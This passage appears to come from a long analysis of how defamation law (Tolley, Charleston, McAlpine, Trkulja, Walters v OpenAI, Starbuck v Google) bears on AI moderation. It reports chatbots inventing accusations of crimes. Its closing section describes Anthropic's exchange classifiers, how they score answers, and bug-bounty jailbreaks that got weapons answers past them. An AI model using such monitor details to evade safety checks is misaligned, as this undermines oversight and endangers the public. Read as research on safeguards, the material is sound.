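Knowing a user's age does not guarantee protection, though. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media. A tester posing as a 13-year-old, on an account linked to a parent, talked for 15 minutes about harming herself without the system alerting the parent.

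### Can a moderator apply an audience test?

The moderator's main difficulty is that whether the material is lawful depends on who the reader is, which it usually cannot verify. It has more information than the website operators in *Paxton*, because users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, but nothing as reliable as a passport unless it asks for one. It should at least use any information in the prompt about other readers, as with the bedtime story.

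An audience test also has to specify which reader counts. Defamation courts can imagine an ordinary reader without knowing anything about the real one, but under *GS* the actual recipient is decisive. Even "a minor" is vague, and the parties in *Paxton* disagreed about whether the Texas law covered material unsuitable for a toddler or only material unsuitable for every minor, including 17-year-olds. The justices left this open, though they suggested that an adolescent's perspective made the most sense. An AI company would do better to set separate rules for younger children and older teenagers than to write one rule for an average minor.

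Two judges who see the same identity document will agree about a user's age, but they are much less likely to agree about what harms a user of that age, particularly since the justices in *Ginsberg* upheld New York's law without settled evidence of harm. Written examples for each age group would make moderators more consistent, but could not show that the company had restricted the right material for each group.

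Adults whom the system puts in teen mode notice and complain, but a 14-year-old whom it takes for an adult has little reason to report the mistake. A company that adjusts its system in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it too lax. To measure how often the system mistakes minors for adults, the company needs to test it on users whose ages it has already verified.

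## Headlines, captions and implied meaning in defamation

The ordinary reader whom defamation courts imagine is more patient than many real readers, and some people lose their cases because of it.

According to a summary that Mr Justice Tugendhat quoted in the English case *McAlpine v. Bercow* (2013), the ordinary reader reads between the lines and may do some "loose thinking", but is neither naive nor "avid for scandal". This reader also reads the whole article and represents the people who would read that publication. The publisher's intention makes no difference.

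### Two kinds of innuendo

An innuendo is a defamatory meaning that a publication implies without stating it. Sometimes any ordinary reader can infer it. In June 1928 the chocolate makers J. S. Fry advertised in two national newspapers with a caricature of Cyril Tolley, a well-known amateur golfer. It showed him just after a drive, with a packet of Fry's chocolate sticking out of his pocket. In a limerick underneath, his caddie praised both the shot and the chocolate. Nobody had asked Tolley's permission. He complained that the caricature implied he had agreed to appear in an advertisement, which would have disgraced him as an amateur. He did not claim that the drawing itself was insulting.

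In the House of Lords' *Tolley v J S Fry* (1931), four of the five judges held that a jury could find this meaning. Viscount Dunedin separated two issues. The first, whether people who saw the advertisement would infer that Tolley had consented, depended on the picture and its surroundings. On the second, whether consent would harm him, the court relied on witnesses from the golfing world. A club secretary said that an amateur who did such a thing would have to resign from any reputable club. Fry's own letters did not help its case, because they showed that the firm had thought it "rather bad form" to ask people's consent and that its advertising agents had warned against using two amateur tennis players, who were likely to be upset.

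Other innuendos are clear only to readers who know further facts. In *Cassidy v Daily Mirror* (1929), the newspaper printed a photograph of a man and a woman and announced that they were engaged. The man was already married, and his wife sued and won, because people who knew her as his wife could conclude that she had been living with him unmarried. Other readers would have seen only an engagement announcement. The newspaper did not know about the marriage, but that was no defense.

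English lawyers call this kind a legal innuendo, and it is harder to prove:

- If any ordinary reader could infer the meaning, the claimant relies on the publication and on general knowledge. Witnesses may not testify about how they understood it.
- For a legal innuendo, the claimant must prove the extra facts, show that some readers knew them, and persuade the court that a reasonable person with that knowledge would draw the defamatory conclusion. The publication defames the claimant only in the minds of those readers.

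A moderator who knew a little about amateur sport could have found the problem in *Tolley* by looking at the advertisement, but not the one in *Cassidy*, because nothing on the page mentioned a wife. A chatbot that polishes an engagement notice today cannot tell from the text whether the man is already married, just as the *Daily Mirror* could not.

### A magazine cover and a soap-opera headline

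Jose Solano, the *Baywatch* actor on the cover of *Playgirl*, sued for "false light", a privacy claim that overlaps with defamation. In California, it requires a false impression that tends to injure the plaintiff's reputation. The magazine's best argument was that Solano appeared inside only on page 21, in a T-shirt and sweater, beside a short profile in which he spoke of being a positive role model for his younger brothers.

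The Ninth Circuit thought this was "of little significance". Shops sold the magazine in plastic wrap, so customers could see only the cover before buying it, and a buyer had to turn past many pictures of nude men to reach the profile. The court relied on its earlier decision about Kato Kaelin, O.J. Simpson's houseguest. A tabloid had run the front-page headline "COPS THINK KATO DID IT", and the article didn't explain until 17 pages later that "it" meant perjury. The court held that a jury could find this explanation came too late.

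The court did not accept that appearing in an explicit magazine is enough by itself to support a claim. In another case, a man had made and sold a postcard that showed him shooting himself in the head, and *Hustler* reprinted part of it. He lost because he had no right to choose where his picture appeared. Solano's case differed because the headlines suggested something false about what readers would see of him.

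In Britain, two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* lost a defamation claim over pictures in the *News of the World*. The makers of a pornographic computer game had put the actors' faces on other people's bodies, and the newspaper printed pictures from the game under the headline "Strewth! What's Harold up to with our Madge?" The article explained that the actors were unwitting victims of the game's publishers, as the European Audiovisual Observatory recounts. In the House of Lords, in *Charleston and Another v News Group Newspapers Ltd* (1995), the actors conceded that the article as a whole was not defamatory, but argued that many people would see only the headline and the photographs.

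The judges rejected the claim under what lawyers now call the rule in *Charleston*. A publication has a single meaning, the one an ordinary reader would take from the whole of it. Lord Bridge found it "quite unacceptable" to base a libel claim on a headline and photographs alone on the ground that some people read no further. But he added that whether the text corrects the impression left by a damaging headline also depends on how the newspaper lays out the article.

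The layouts partly explain the different results. The *News of the World* corrected the false impression in the article that went with the pictures. *Playgirl* never corrected it and just printed a modest photograph far from the cover. The courts also applied different tests. The House of Lords allowed only one meaning and one kind of reader. The Ninth Circuit asked whether a jury could reasonably find the damaging meaning, even if an innocent one was available, and was willing to count people who merely glance at headlines in a supermarket queue.

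Solano might therefore have lost in England. English judges expect the ordinary reader to turn to a continuation page, and they read separate items together if these are "sufficiently closely connected as to be regarded as a single publication". That test comes from *Dee v Telegraph Media Group* (2010), which Judge Lewis quoted in *Dale Vince OBE v Associated Newspapers Limited* (2024). The *Playgirl* cover and profile might meet it, because the profile belonged to a feature called "TV Guys" and the same words were on the cover.

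### People who read only the headline

The obvious objection to the rule in *Charleston* is that many people read only the headline, as Lord Nicholls, one of the judges who decided the case, admitted. He thought common sense would make a newspaper liable to people it had defamed in the minds of those readers, but the law had long ago taken a different course. He justified this by saying that readers vary enormously, so the courts need one standard. That standard sometimes works against newspapers too, because they may have to pay damages for a meaning that many of their readers did not see.

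The rule has recently been challenged. In June 2023 the *Daily Mail* printed the headline "Labour repays £100,000 to 'sex harassment' donor" above two photographs of Dale Vince, a green-energy businessman, at a climate protest. The article made clear that the donor in the headline was another man, Davide Serra.

Vince sued for libel and tried to avoid *Charleston* by pleading a legal innuendo. The extra fact he relied on was that headlines and pictures in the popular press accurately summarize the articles below them, so readers who knew this did not need to read further. Lewis dismissed the claim. He considered this an opinion rather than a fact, and pointed out that Vince himself was complaining about a headline and photographs that did *not* summarize the article accurately.

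Vince then won under data protection law, which requires publishers to use personal information fairly. In *Dale Vince v. Associated Newspapers Limited* (2026), Sir Geoffrey Vos held for the Court of Appeal that the layout was misleading, even if the complete article was not defamatory. He accepted without further evidence that "many readers do not read further than headlines and pictures". He also gave great weight to the newspaper industry's code, under which editors should avoid headlines that the text does not support.

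Sutherland (2026) warned in *Vince v Associated Newspapers, Court of Appeal upholds claim* that the decision could upset defamation law's balance between reputation and free expression. Double (2026) replied in *Vince v Associated Newspapers* that it dealt with a long-recognized unfairness. Double has the better argument about fairness, since the newspaper chose the layout, but Sutherland is right to worry about uncertainty, since publishers now face different rules for the same page. In August, the law firm Simkins noted in *Headline news* (2026) that the newspaper might still appeal, and that social media posts and paywalls often leave readers with only the headline and a short extract.

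A chatbot's answer can mislead in the same way. Suppose a user asks whether a particular dentist has lost her licence. The answer opens with a bold line saying the regulator struck her off after a patient died, then explains four paragraphs later that this was a different dentist with the same name. Under *Charleston* the answer is probably not defamatory, but a user who reads only the first line and cancels an appointment has been misled. A moderator should therefore read the whole answer but give a correction full weight only when it is close to the accusation. This is largely consistent with Lord Bridge's remark about layout.

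A moderator that checks an answer while the system is still writing it cannot apply a whole-publication rule, because it has not seen the end. If it stops the answer at the first damaging sentence, it will also block answers that go on to correct a rumor. A general notice that chatbots make mistakes is a separate issue, which a Georgia court considered in *Walters v. OpenAI*.

### A tweet and a Facebook post

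The setting can also lie outside the publication. On November 2, 2012, the BBC program *Newsnight* broadcast a man's allegation that a leading Conservative politician of the Thatcher years had abused him as a boy in a Welsh children's home. The program did not name the politician. Two days later Sally Bercow, the wife of the Speaker of the House of Commons, asked her more than 56,000 Twitter followers: "Why is Lord McAlpine trending? \*Innocent face\*". McAlpine had been a senior Conservative official under Thatcher. He was innocent, and the accuser had misidentified his abuser.

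Bercow said she had asked a neutral question, but Tugendhat ruled that the tweet meant McAlpine had sexually abused boys in care. Both sides agreed that "innocent face" worked like a stage direction, and Tugendhat could see no sensible reason for including it if she only wanted an answer. McAlpine had left public life years earlier and was not otherwise in the news. Many of Bercow's followers probably shared her interest in politics and knew about the broadcast. They would reasonably infer that she had supplied "the last piece in the jigsaw".

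The judge found that an ordinary follower would see this meaning. In case he was wrong, he also found a legal innuendo for the smaller number of followers who knew of McAlpine's political career. *McAlpine v Bercow (No.2), Sally Bercow's tweet was defamatory* (Tomlinson, 2013) reports that the parties then settled.

A week earlier, the same seven words would have meant very little. A moderator would have needed to know what was in the news that weekend, and a classifier trained a few months before would have lacked that information. It could also have failed to detect the irony, although "innocent face" is an unusually clear clue. A company could give its moderator access to current news, but this would take time and would sometimes cause it to treat sincere questions about why somebody is trending as suspicious.

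In *Stocker v Stocker*, a judge made the opposite mistake and read too much into a casual remark. In a 2012 Facebook exchange, Nicola Stocker told her former husband's new partner that he had "tried to strangle" her, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Stocker (Appellant) v Stocker (Respondent) [2019] UKSC 17* (2019). He sued, and the trial judge started from dictionary definitions and concluded that she had accused him of trying to kill her. The Supreme Court held that this was an error of law. An ordinary reader would have understood that he had gripped her by the throat and applied force, as UKSC Blog's *Stocker v Stocker [2019] UKSC 17* explains. The human rights organization JUSTICE, in *Stocker (Appellant) v Stocker (Respondent) [2019] UKSC 17*, quotes the court's advice that judges must remember how people write and read posts and tweets.

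The same advice applies to AI moderation. A classifier that flags the word "strangle" makes the trial judge's mistake in a cruder form. But people probably read a chatbot's answers differently from tweets. Someone who asks a factual question usually expects a factual answer, so a name alone in reply to "Who did it?" is a more definite accusation than the same name amid gossip.

### The American limit on implied defamation

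US courts are more cautious about implied meanings, because a suspicious reader can infer almost anything from true facts. During the Gulf crisis of 1990, Roger Chapin's charity sold boxes of snacks for American troops at $15 each. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* reported that the contents of each box were worth about $8 wholesale, said it was unclear where the rest of the money went, and asked who would benefit more, the soldiers or Chapin. Chapin sued, arguing that the article implied he was pocketing the proceeds.

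In *Chapin v. Knight-Ridder* (1993), Judge Hall, writing for a federal appeals court, ruled against Chapin. When the stated facts are true, a plaintiff must show more than that a reader could reasonably infer something false. The language must also "affirmatively suggest that the author intends or endorses the inference". The article gave both favorable and unfavorable answers to its own questions and adopted neither. Hall accepted that a question can be defamatory, but only if a reasonable reader would take it as an assertion. The charity's own figures also showed that the contents cost even less than the newspaper thought, about $5.50.

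In English law, by contrast, the publisher's intention is irrelevant to meaning. The difference is smaller in practice, because *Chapin* requires signs of endorsement in the language itself. Bercow's "innocent face" would be a good example of this. Virginia, whose law applied in *Chapin*, has since moved closer to a test of actual purpose. Its courts now require a statement "designed and intended" to imply the false facts, according to Virginia Defamation Lawyer's *Ferrum College Found Not Liable for Implied Defamation*.

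The endorsement rule would help a moderator avoid treating an accurate summary of a charity's accounts as an accusation of theft. But the rule assumes one author, and in an exchange with a chatbot, the user may make the accusation while the chatbot only provides accurate facts.

### A neutral biography under a damaging heading

Suppose a user gives an AI system a few details about his neighbor, Alan Pryce, asks for a neutral 80-word biography, and says it will go on the street's website under the heading "Local offenders". The system writes that Pryce is 58, drove buses until he retired, has lived on the street since 1994 and grows dahlias.

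That heading would lead any ordinary reader to take Pryce for a criminal, even though he could hardly object to the biography itself. This is very close to *Tolley*, where the advertisement around an innocent drawing made it defamatory. The neutral tone does not help Pryce and may even make the page look more official.

*Charleston* does not help the user either, because nothing in the biography contradicts the heading. A sentence saying that Pryce has no convictions would contradict it, but the system cannot know whether that is true, and the user could delete it. Under *Chapin*, the biography alone does not endorse any accusation, but the heading the user chose does. A moderator would therefore allow the exchange if it applied *Chapin* only to the output, but not if it considered the planned page.

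The wording of a heading affects how serious its implied meaning is. In *Lewis v. Daily Telegraph Ltd* (1964), the House of Lords held that an ordinary reader would not infer guilt of fraud from a report that the police were investigating a company. For the same reason, a heading such as "Police inquiries in our street" would be less serious, though still damaging.

The moderator can see the heading because the user mentioned it. If he mentioned it several turns earlier, the moderator can sensibly follow the test in *Dee* and read the turns together if they are closely enough connected to form one piece of work. If he never mentions it, the moderator cannot take it into account. The moderator also cannot see whether a court convicted Pryce last month, and if one did, the page might be accurate.

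A moderator usually can't detect a legal innuendo either, but a conversation sometimes contains the extra facts that create it. A user might explain that everyone at her club believes whoever left early on Friday stole the cash, and then ask for minutes recording that Priya left at nine. The minutes look harmless on their own, but a moderator with access to the conversation can infer that members will think Priya stole the cash.

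A moderator should read the biography as an ordinary visitor to the street's website would, not as the user does, since he already knows what he means by it. The visitor must also be a fairly typical member of society. In the Court of Appeal's decision in *Tolley v J S Fry and Sons Ltd* (1930), Lord Justice Greer said that it is not defamatory to lower someone only in the eyes of a particular section of the community. A biography saying that Pryce had reported a burglar to the police might ruin his standing among burglars, but a moderator should allow it.

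Almost any two judges would agree about "Local offenders", but they would agree much less often about subtler implications. Nine judges considered whether the advertisement could have the meaning Tolley alleged, and six thought it could. In *Chapin*, one of the three appeal judges dissented and would have let the case continue. Moderators should probably act only on implications that are nearly as plain as the heading's. It is harder to say how they should choose between two plausible readings.

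If the moderator wrongly allows the biography, Pryce's neighbors may shun him or worse, and he is not in the conversation to object. A wrong refusal delays a local reporter with a genuine court record by only a few minutes, since 80 words are easy to write. For the same reason, a refusal won't do much to stop a malicious user. A better response is to ask what the court convicted Pryce of, when, and where the record is, and to put those details in the biography. An honest user can supply them, which makes the page more informative. To get the same biography, a dishonest user has to invent a specific conviction, which Pryce can disprove much more easily than a heading. If the user has no details, the system should decline to write anything for that page.

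## Courts that have judged an answer together with the user's question

Unlike a newspaper reader, the user of a search engine or chatbot supplies some of the words, and courts have had to decide whether those words affect the meaning of the answer. Judges in Australia, Germany and the United States have mostly treated the user's words as relevant. They disagree much more about how well the user is expected to understand the machine.

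### Photographs of Melbourne criminals

Milorad Trkulja, also known as Michael, complained that Google showed his photograph to people who searched for phrases such as "melbourne underworld criminals". The photograph appeared among pictures of well-known convicted criminals. Anyone who typed "michael trk" also got predictions such as "michael trkulja criminal".

Google asked the courts in the state of Victoria to end the case before trial. The first judge refused, but the state's Court of Appeal thought the claim was hopeless. It reasoned that users know a machine instantly assembles the results from an enormous number of pages. One search had returned pictures of a tram and of Marlon Brando as the Godfather, so the court thought a user would "very probably perceive a disconnect" between the search and the pictures.

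In *Trkulja v Google LLC* (2018), the High Court of Australia unanimously revived Trkulja's claim. The five judges reasoned that someone who searches for Melbourne criminals expects the results to be connected to them, and the most obvious connection is that at least some of the people shown are criminals. The picture of Brando doesn't change this, because users can see that he doesn't belong, but few would recognize Trkulja. A jury could find that users would take an unknown man shown among notorious criminals for one of them.

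Trkulja's photograph is not an accusation by itself, and neither is the name "Daniel Marsh" until it answers a question about which teacher the police arrested.

The High Court's imagined reader was "an ordinary reasonable person who has made the Google search in issue". This person knows what they typed, but the judges would not assume that they know how Google produces its results. The judges said this knowledge varies widely and left open whether courts should assume a midpoint. Evidence at trial might even show that courts need to consider beginners and experienced users separately.

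The High Court was equally cautious about a post that called Trkulja a former hitman and ended with the word "Streisand'd". The Court of Appeal had read that word as a reference to his earlier successful lawsuit, apparently with help from Wikipedia. (The "Streisand effect" is the extra attention people draw to something by trying to suppress it.) The High Court replied that nobody had suggested an ordinary user would know the word.

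The Court of Appeal had also assumed that one user knew the contents of all 27 pages of results. The High Court pointed out that Trkulja's written claim paired each search with its own results, because a different person might have made each search. His lawyer did not press the point. One person normally sends all the prompts in a chatbot conversation, so there is much less reason to separate them.

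The judges decided only that the claim could continue. They thought Google's liability might eventually depend on a defense for distributors who spread defamatory material innocently.

### A man's name and one suggested word

In Trkulja's image searches, the user typed the accusation and Google returned his picture. In a German case, the accusation came from Google. The court calls the man R.S., and he had founded a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics. When he typed his name into Google's search box in May 2010, autocomplete suggested adding "Scientology" or "Betrug" (German for "fraud").

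The appeal court in Cologne ruled against R.S. It thought users would understand only that other people had searched for these words together or that the words appeared together on some web page, which was true. R.S. and his company had submitted a survey of users and asked the court to commission another from an expert. The judges said they didn't need an expert survey because they were ordinary users themselves.

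In *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) overturned the decision. It interpreted the suggestions as an unprejudiced and reasonable audience would. Such people expect a suggestion to have some real connection with the name they typed, or at least think this possible, because Google designs the feature to be helpful and bases it on what other users enter most often. The BGH concluded that the suggestions stated a factual link between R.S. and fraud or Scientology.

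This reading goes rather far, because a user who thinks a link is possible may click on the suggestion to find out whether there is one. But the BGH also limited liability. It held that the suggestions were Google's own content, but that Google is generally responsible only after it learns of a violation. The case went back to Cologne, where the appeal court found that Google had removed "Betrug" quickly enough to meet its duty, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

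### *Walters* and the lawsuit that ChatGPT could not open

Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was researching a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. He pasted passages from the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarized them accurately. Then he gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT warned him that it could not open links and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. When he tried again, it produced a completely different summary, in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. ChatGPT had invented the accusation, and Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

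Riehl was unusually well placed to notice the mistake, since he sat on the foundation's board and Walters was one of its media spokesmen. He also knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up and had seen OpenAI's warnings about it. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Riehl established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds:

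- The output had no defamatory meaning, because "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position" could not have concluded that it communicated actual facts.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, whether by the ordinary standard of negligence or the stricter one for public figures.
- He could not recover damages. He had conceded that he suffered no actual loss, and he had not asked for the retraction that Georgia law requires before punitive damages.

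Any one of these grounds would have decided the case, so the court did not need its ruling on meaning. Walters also did not answer the evidence from OpenAI's expert. Goldman thinks Walters should have dropped the case as soon as he admitted he had lost nothing, and that such a weak claim offers only limited lessons. Inforrm, a media law blog, also finds the result hard to dispute on its facts, but adds that the court did not establish a general "reasonable AI user" test.

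### The same answer for someone who knows less

Suppose the secretary of a shooting club, who has never used a chatbot, is thinking of inviting Walters to speak at a dinner. She asks ChatGPT whether anyone has accused him of misusing money, and it replies that he has been accused of embezzling from the foundation. She has read the same false accusation as Riehl, but her position is different from his in almost every other way.

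| Circumstance | Riehl | The club secretary | Can a moderator see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that ChatGPT could not open the document | Received one | Received none | Yes |
| Conflicting answers in the conversation | Saw two summaries | Saw one answer | Yes |
| Lawsuit too recent for the training data | Knew this | Has never heard of the lawsuit | Yes, if it knows when the lawsuit began |
| Past experience of invented answers | Had some | Has none | Only from earlier conversations, if at all |
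| Inside knowledge of the foundation | Was on its board | Has none | Only if the user mentions it |
| General notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes | Saw it repeatedly | May have seen it once | Yes |

Only the general notice remains, and she may not have read it. A reasonable reader in her position could easily conclude that someone had really accused Walters of embezzlement. If she then invites another speaker, Walters has also lost a fee, which would weaken OpenAI's argument about damages. OpenAI might still win because Walters would have to prove fault.

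The word "position" is ambiguous. It can mean what the user saw on the screen, which would be the same for anyone who had that conversation. It can also include what the user privately knew, or even whether the user believed the answer. Goldman summarizes the court's conclusion as depending on Riehl's disbelief. A moderator can use what was on the screen, but it can't wait 90 minutes to find out whether the user believed the answer.

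### Twenty-two statements about Robby Starbuck

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements that he says its AI tools made between August and October 2025. They included claims that he had sexually assaulted several women, taken part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol, and shot a man in the leg. Two mentioned an ex-wife who doesn't exist. He had earlier brought a similar case over a Meta chatbot but later dropped it, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

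Google asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, relying partly on *Walters*. Judge Meghan Adams refused on July 24, 2026. At this stage, a Delaware judge must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and consider only whether the plaintiff could possibly win, so her ruling doesn't establish that Google defamed anyone. For the purposes of its motion, Google had accepted that an AI output can be defamatory.

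Adams thought *Walters* did not help Google at this stage of the case. The Georgia court had ruled after both sides gathered evidence about what Riehl saw and knew, but she had no such evidence about the people who read the statements about Starbuck. She also rejected the idea that a reader must have believed the accusation. In Delaware, a plaintiff must prove only that a reader would understand it as defamatory.

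She took a similar approach to Google's disclaimers. Starbuck's complaint did not mention any, and she would not accept Google's account of them without evidence. She could not tell how prominent they were, what they said, or whether the people researching Starbuck had seen them. Google can raise the argument again later.

Starbuck had a little evidence about readers. Two people had approached him about what Google's AI told them. One asked whether the assault allegations were true, and the other apparently believed that he had been at the Capitol. He also alleged that, according to the AI's own output, it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he could not reasonably accuse the system of routinely producing falsehoods and then rely on its output. Adams accepted that the number might be true, which was enough at that stage of the case.

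He also relied on the system's statement that Google had deliberately designed it to be biased against people like him. Google suggested that someone had manipulated the system into producing this statement. That may well be right, but a court would need the prompts to find out. Such a statement is better evidence if the chatbot produced it without being told to, though even then it isn't necessarily based on any information about the chatbot's design. The opinion lists the 22 statements and their dates but not the questions that led to them, and those questions could matter just as much to what the statements meant.

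### "Yes" to a search about a scam

Two related publishing companies in Munich found that a Google search for one of their names and "Betrugsmasche" (scam) produced a damaging AI Overview, the summary that Google's AI writes above the ordinary results. Google's autocomplete had suggested "Betrugsmasche". One overview began with "Yes" and said that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It then listed typical features of the supposed scam and gave advice to victims.

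In LG München I (2026), decided on May 28, the regional court found that the AI had confused the publishers with other businesses. The first article in the AI's list of sources was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers. The court issued an interim injunction against most of the statements.

Google argued that it was only presenting what other websites said. The judges disagreed, because the overview evaluated the results in its own words and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. They distinguished the BGH's autocomplete decision because Google had now supplied an answer rather than a question. Part of their evidence was the overview's opening "Yes", which means nothing alone but confirms the user's suspicion after a search about a scam.

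Like the BGH, they also relied on the objective meaning for an unprejudiced and reasonable audience. Surrounding circumstances can affect this meaning only if the audience could recognize them. That limit suits a moderator because it excludes knowledge the user could not have had.

The publishers won only in part. The court refused to bar Google from claiming that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, because neither overview said this. At most, a reader might infer it from the rest. The court held that an implied claim is unlawful only if it asserts a fact and the text leads the reader inescapably to it.

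*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the theory of liability as unusual. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) suggests that the ruling could affect every AI answer engine if it holds. It may not, because Google announced in June that it intended to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital (2026).

The ruling is also narrower than this suggests. The judges did not need to decide whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained on February 2. A search eight days later still produced much the same text. Google eventually showed overviews that warned users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm, but this did not prevent the injunction, because Google had not given a binding promise and the old text might return.

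### Whether a general disclaimer changes the meaning

Google also made the disclaimer argument in January 2026, in an Illinois federal case about a man whom an AI Overview had allegedly defamed. Law360's *Google* (2026) reported that the company argued the disclaimers stop ordinary users from taking these answers as fact. That argument would cover almost everyone, whereas the Georgia court in *Walters* considered a particular journalist who had received repeated warnings and knew the system's faults.

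Goldman points out that if disclaimers are enough by themselves, people can no longer win lawsuits of this kind. A company could publish any accusation its system invented, as long as it included a line of small print warning that AI makes mistakes.

Google argued before the Munich court that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges replied that a speaker is normally liable for a false statement even if the audience could have discovered the truth. They compared the overview to a front-page headline that is complete in itself. German law, unlike the English rule in *Charleston*, protects people against such a headline even if many readers never turn to the article. The judges added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to treat it as unreliable and read all the linked pages.

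The two courts were judging different facts, though. Riehl had received repeated warnings, while the Munich judges said the overview contained no indication that it might be unreliable. A prominent warning could have weakened part of their reasoning, but it would not have affected their point that a reader's ability to check does not excuse the speaker.

In *Trkulja*, the High Court of Australia discussed its earlier decision about the "sponsored links" beside Google's results. Ordinary users understood that these links came from advertisers, because each carried the heading "Sponsored Links" and the advertiser's web address. The label changed how they understood that particular text. A notice that appears under every answer is much less informative, because it is the same whether the answer is true or invented.

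Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot is right in 95 of every 100 answers about people. The club secretary reads the notice, takes it completely seriously, and then reads in the chatbot's answer that Walters stands accused of embezzlement. She should still think this is probably true, and she doesn't have to be certain to invite someone else.

A moderator should therefore give very little weight to general disclaimers and much more to a specific warning, such as "I could not open that document, so I do not know what it says about Mr. Walters", especially if the warning is right beside the claim. Even with such a warning, the answering system should leave the claim out, because it has no good reason to guess who is accused in a document it has not read.

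The effect of a notice also depends on how much people trust AI, which can change. Inforrm expects users to check answers less as they come to rely on these systems. If they do, the Georgia court's assumption about sensible readers will become harder to defend, even if the wording of the notice stays the same. A company could measure a notice's effect by showing people a false accusation with and without its usual notice and asking what they believe about the person accused.

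### Could a moderator judge from the user's position?

A moderator with access to the conversation can see much of what mattered in *Walters*: the failed link, the warning and the contradictory summaries. But it can't see what the user knows from other sources. Users may say what they know, but a moderator should be careful about believing them. Someone who wants a convincing accusation against a neighbor can write "I know this isn't true", get the text, and send it to other neighbors without that sentence.

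The moderator should therefore read an answer as an ordinary person would after sending the same prompts and seeing the same replies. This reader is close to the High Court's in *Trkulja*, and the moderator doesn't have to guess the actual user's education or experience. The moderator can also take into account knowledge the user has shown in the conversation if it makes a false belief more likely. For instance, if the user has said that only one person had the key to the office safe, the answer "whoever had the key took the money" identifies that person. The moderator should be slower to assume that the user knows something that would make an accusation harmless. If the user plans to show the output to others, the moderator must also consider those readers, who will not have seen the warnings in the conversation.

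Judges often disagreed about what users understand. The Australian courts reached opposite conclusions about the same photographs, and the German courts about the same two suggested words. In both countries the dispute was largely about whether people see search results as meaningful or as the by-product of an algorithm. A chatbot that answers a direct question in a complete sentence leaves less room for that disagreement. Moderators should also be able to agree on which warnings appeared in a conversation, even if they disagree about how many users would have taken notice of them.

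A moderator that assumes users know more than they do will let false accusations through to people who believe them. The victims may not find out for a long time, because each answer appears on one user's screen. Two people raised such statements with Starbuck in person, but most users will never meet the person they have read about. Complaints are therefore a poor way to discover these errors, but a company that receives one should at least stop the same false claim from coming back. To do so, it must check new answers for the claim itself and not just the old wording, since the system can phrase it differently each time.

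If the moderator assumes the user knows too little, a journalist like Riehl can't get help with a real lawsuit. But the moderator rarely has to choose between an invented accusation and a refusal. ChatGPT summarized the complaint correctly when it worked from text Riehl pasted in. When the link failed, it could have asked him to paste in the rest.

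## What classifiers gain from reading the prompt with the output

The High Court of Australia assumed that a reader of Google's results knew what they had typed. Some AI companies now let their classifiers see the prompt along with the output, but they do so because people were getting dangerous information past classifiers that checked the two separately. The best-documented example is *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Hoagy Cunningham, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Their results are encouraging, but they rest on very few events and concern only weapons.

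### How an exchange classifier works

Anthropic's older system had two classifiers. One read the prompt before Claude answered. The other read the answer as Claude wrote it, without the prompt. An exchange classifier replaces both and works in this order:

1. It reads the prompt alone and can block it before Claude writes anything.
2. While Claude writes, it scores the answer in batches of tokens (words or parts of words), with the prompt and everything written so far in view.
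3. If the score crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer.

The engineers did not train a special model for this. They took their ordinary prompt classifier and ran it on the whole exchange.

Running a capable classifier on every answer takes a lot of compute, so they later added a lighter first stage that reads every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive second stage. The first stage can be overly suspicious because its false alarms lead to a second look, not a refusal. In the final version, the first stage is a "probe", a tiny classifier that reuses numbers Claude already computes while writing. It sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage, which decided using a weighted average of both stages' scores.

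Each training example has one label, harmful or harmless, for the entire exchange, although some researchers label the user's intent and the answer's content separately. A single label suits harm that depends on context, because nobody has to decide whether the prompt or the answer is to blame. But it makes training harder for a classifier that must decide partway through an answer. If two answers share a harmless first paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous, that paragraph appears under both labels, and ordinary training would push the classifier to rate it as 50% likely to be harmful.

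Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by giving positions in an answer more weight in training when the classifier scores them as more likely to be harmful. A position's weight is proportional to e^z, where z is the classifier's score at that position, averaged over 16 tokens. A position with a score of +2 therefore counts about 400 times as much as one with −4. Training barely penalizes the classifier for giving a low score to the innocent start of a harmful answer. It heavily penalizes a high score in a harmless answer, because one false alarm blocks the rest of the answer.

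This doesn't help when the damaging part comes first, as in the answer that accused a dentist and corrected itself four paragraphs later.

### Thirteen failures against two

Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could get Claude to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted a serious failure whenever a single method produced answers to more than five questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The separate checks had 13 serious failures in 695,000 test queries. The exchange classifier had two in 226,000, about half the rate. It cost about 50% more to run.

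Two failures are weak evidence that the exchange classifier is better. It received about a quarter of all the queries, so if the systems were equally good, it would average between three and four of the 15 failures, and chance alone would give it two or fewer about one time in four. The result is compatible with a true rate from one failure in 930,000 queries to one in 31,000, which is worse than the rate measured for the separate checks. Even these calculations overstate the strength of the evidence, because they treat every query as an independent attempt, while a tester may send thousands of queries testing one idea.

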